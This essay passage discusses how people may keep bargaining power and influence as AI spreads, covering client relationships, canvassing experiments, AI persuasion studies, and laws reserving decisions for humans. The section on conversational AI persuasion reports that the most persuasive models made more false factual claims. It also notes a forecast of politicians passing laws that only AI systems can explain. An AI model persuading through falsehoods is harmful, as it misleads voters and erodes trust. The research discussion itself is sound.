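Bargaining power depends on what the other side would lose if you walked away. If someone refuses an agent's offer of $60 to attend a trade meeting, the agent can hire the next applicant. The median job in Mehta and Deshkumar's data had 29 applicants. An account manager who has looked after the same clients for ten years can have more power. Suppose those clients bring the firm $500,000 a year in profit, and clients worth 40% of that would follow the manager to a rival. The firm then stands to lose $200,000 a year. The manager can ask for a raise, and can have some hope that the firm will listen to objections to moving the clients to a chatbot.

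Both of them might attend the same meeting. The difference is that the account manager holds the relationship, and can take it elsewhere.

There is good evidence that such relationships are worth money. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen studied Washington lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue fell by 24% on average. The lobbyists still knew as much about policy and procedure, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection. This kind of power is fragile, however, because it depends on someone else staying in office.

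Employers have reason to keep client relationships from depending on any one employee. They assign several people to each client, keep records of every call, and sometimes ask staff to sign agreements not to take clients with them when they leave. AI makes the records far more useful, because software can summarize ten years of correspondence for a new account manager in minutes. That would be enough for a client who mainly wants the firm to remember what they said last time, but not for one who is fond of the previous account manager.

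### What a visit can change

Election campaigns provide some of the best evidence on whether visiting people influences them, because campaigns can choose at random whom to visit. *The Effects of Canvassing, Telephone Calls, and Direct Mail on Voter Turnout* (2000) reports an experiment that Alan Gerber and Donald Green ran with about 30,000 registered voters in New Haven in 1998. A visit raised turnout by nearly 9 percentage points among the people canvassers managed to reach. A mailing added about half a point, and calls from a commercial phone bank added nothing. In later experiments, chatty calls from volunteers did raise turnout, though by less than visits, so some of the difference came from the quality of the conversation.

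Persuading people whom to vote for is much harder. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), and their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. The experiments covered visits as well as calls, mail and advertisements.

The same two researchers also found a kind of visit that works. In *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016), canvassers in Miami spent about ten minutes asking voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to compare it with the experience of transgender people. Prejudice fell and was still lower three months later. In a later experiment on attitudes to immigrants, the effect disappeared when canvassers gave only arguments and left out the exchange of personal stories, so visiting in person wasn't enough by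 itself.

Getting a meeting with a politician may be a result of influence as much as a cause of it. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The group told a random selection of offices that the attendees were donors, and told the rest only that they were local constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew about the donations. Attendees described only as constituents usually got a junior member of staff.

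Diplomats spend a great deal to bring leaders together, but the effects are hard to measure because researchers can't assign summits at random. In *State Visits and International Trade* (2007), Volker Nitsch found that a visit by a French, German or American leader was associated with 8 to 10% higher exports to the host country. However, leaders may choose to visit countries where business is already picking up, and companies often wait for a visit to sign contracts.

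Individual meetings seem to have mattered. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on little when they met in Geneva in 1985, but many historians think they began to trust each other there, which helped them sign a treaty banning a whole class of missiles two years later. Neville Chamberlain met Adolf Hitler in 1938 and came away believing Hitler would keep his word, so meeting in person gave Hitler influence over him. Being present was not enough to give the interpreters at Geneva a say in the treaty.

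### Persuasion without a visitor

AI can now try to persuade people. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with a model by text. These conversations shifted opinions considerably more than reading a message written by the same kind of model, and around two fifths of the shift remained a month later. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring its arguments to the individual helped much less. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and more of those claims were false than with less persuasive models.

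*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), by Hause Lin and colleagues, reports similar experiments before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Chatbots that argued for one of the main candidates moved opposing voters by up to about 4 points on a 100-point scale in the United States, and by about 10 points in the other two countries. These shifts are larger than researchers typically find for political advertisements.

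These figures are not directly comparable with Kalla and Broockman's average of zero. The participants had agreed to take part, were paid, and gave their opinions right after the conversation. Most field experiments reach voters who were busy with something else and measure the effect days or weeks later. The evidence is also more mixed for speech than for text. In Luo's sales experiment, a phone chatbot sold as well as experienced staff when it did not identify itself as a machine, but purchases fell sharply when it did.

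A visitor's main advantage over a chatbot may be that people open the door. Suppose a canvasser earns $25 an hour and has five conversations in that time. Each conversation costs $5, so 5,000 of them cost $25,000. If the campaign instead sends a million voters a link to a chatbot, and one in 200 uses it, it gets the same number of conversations for $500, at 10 cents each. But the voters who click are probably those who already enjoy arguing about politics, while the canvasser also meets people who would never have clicked. If every campaign used chatbots, voters might become harder to reach that way, and a visit from a neighbor would be worth more.

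Cheap persuasion also makes campaigns less dependent on volunteers. Volunteers have to believe in a candidate to give up their free time, and they can quit if they dislike the message, so a candidate who relies on them has to keep them reasonably happy. A candidate who can buy the conversations needs money instead, and a chatbot will deliver whatever message the campaign sets, within its developer's limits. Kulveit and colleagues' argument applies here on a small scale, because volunteers influenced the campaign as well as the voters.

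### Decisions reserved for people

Some people will keep influence because the law requires a human to decide. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires every company director to be human. Americans accused of serious crimes have a right to a jury. In 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, though licensed therapists may use it for tasks such as scheduling.

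Few of these laws require anyone to meet. Most American states used to require people to sign important documents in the same room as a notary, an official who checks their identity. More than forty now permanently allow signing by video, many of them since the pandemic, but they still require a human notary.

The economist Daniel Susskind distinguishes such rules from a preference for human service. A patient may prefer a human doctor, but many people think a judge *ought* to be human, even if the defendant doesn't mind. Susskind calls these beliefs "moral limits" to automation. Some people argue that only a person can be held responsible for a verdict or exercise real moral judgment. Others value the solidarity between a defendant and a judge who could, in principle, have been the one on trial.

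Susskind doubts that such limits will hold if people also care about results. If human judges wrongly convicted 2 in every 100 defendants and a machine wrongly convicted 1 in 10,000, keeping human judges would mean 2,000 wrongful convictions per 100,000 defendants instead of 10. Someone could consistently accept this, but most people who now favor human judges have never had to face the choice.

Trammell thinks such rules are transitional because more efficient AI-run systems will win out. Whether that happens depends on how much a slower system harms the country that keeps it. A country whose army waits for human approval might lose a war, and a stock exchange that waited for it would lose its traders. Slow juries cause delays and expense, but citizens are unlikely to emigrate because of them. Rules about juries could therefore last much longer than rules about weapons.

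Minor rules of this kind can last for decades. New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own gas since 1949. Oregon lifted a similar ban in 2023, after more than seventy years. Self-service pumps were available, but the rule cost each driver little and many people liked it. It preserved the attendants' jobs but gave them no particular influence, since almost anyone can pump gas.

Judges and legislators are better placed than gas attendants to protect their jobs, because they help write or interpret the rules about who may do their work. Partly for this reason, Drago and Laine expect politics to be among the occupations that AI affects least. But in The Intelligence Curse, they warn that institutional reforms alone won't be stable once people lose their economic importance, so they want technology that keeps people useful. Norway's experience suggests that good institutions can last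 for decades if they are in place before the oil money arrives. It isn't a full test, however, because the government still needed Norwegian workers.

A rule can also stay in force after the person whose role it protects has stopped making the decisions. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months using software that flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If ProPublica is right, a doctor signed every rejection but hardly considered any of them. Kulveit and colleagues foresee the same thing in government, with politicians formally passing laws that AI systems have drafted and only AI systems can explain.

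Human review is meaningful only if the reviewer has enough time, some information that doesn't come from the system under review, and no penalty for disagreeing with it. Reviewing 300,000 claims at ten minutes each would take 50,000 hours, or a year's work for about 25 doctors. An insurer could afford to hire them, and they could do the reviews without meeting any patients.
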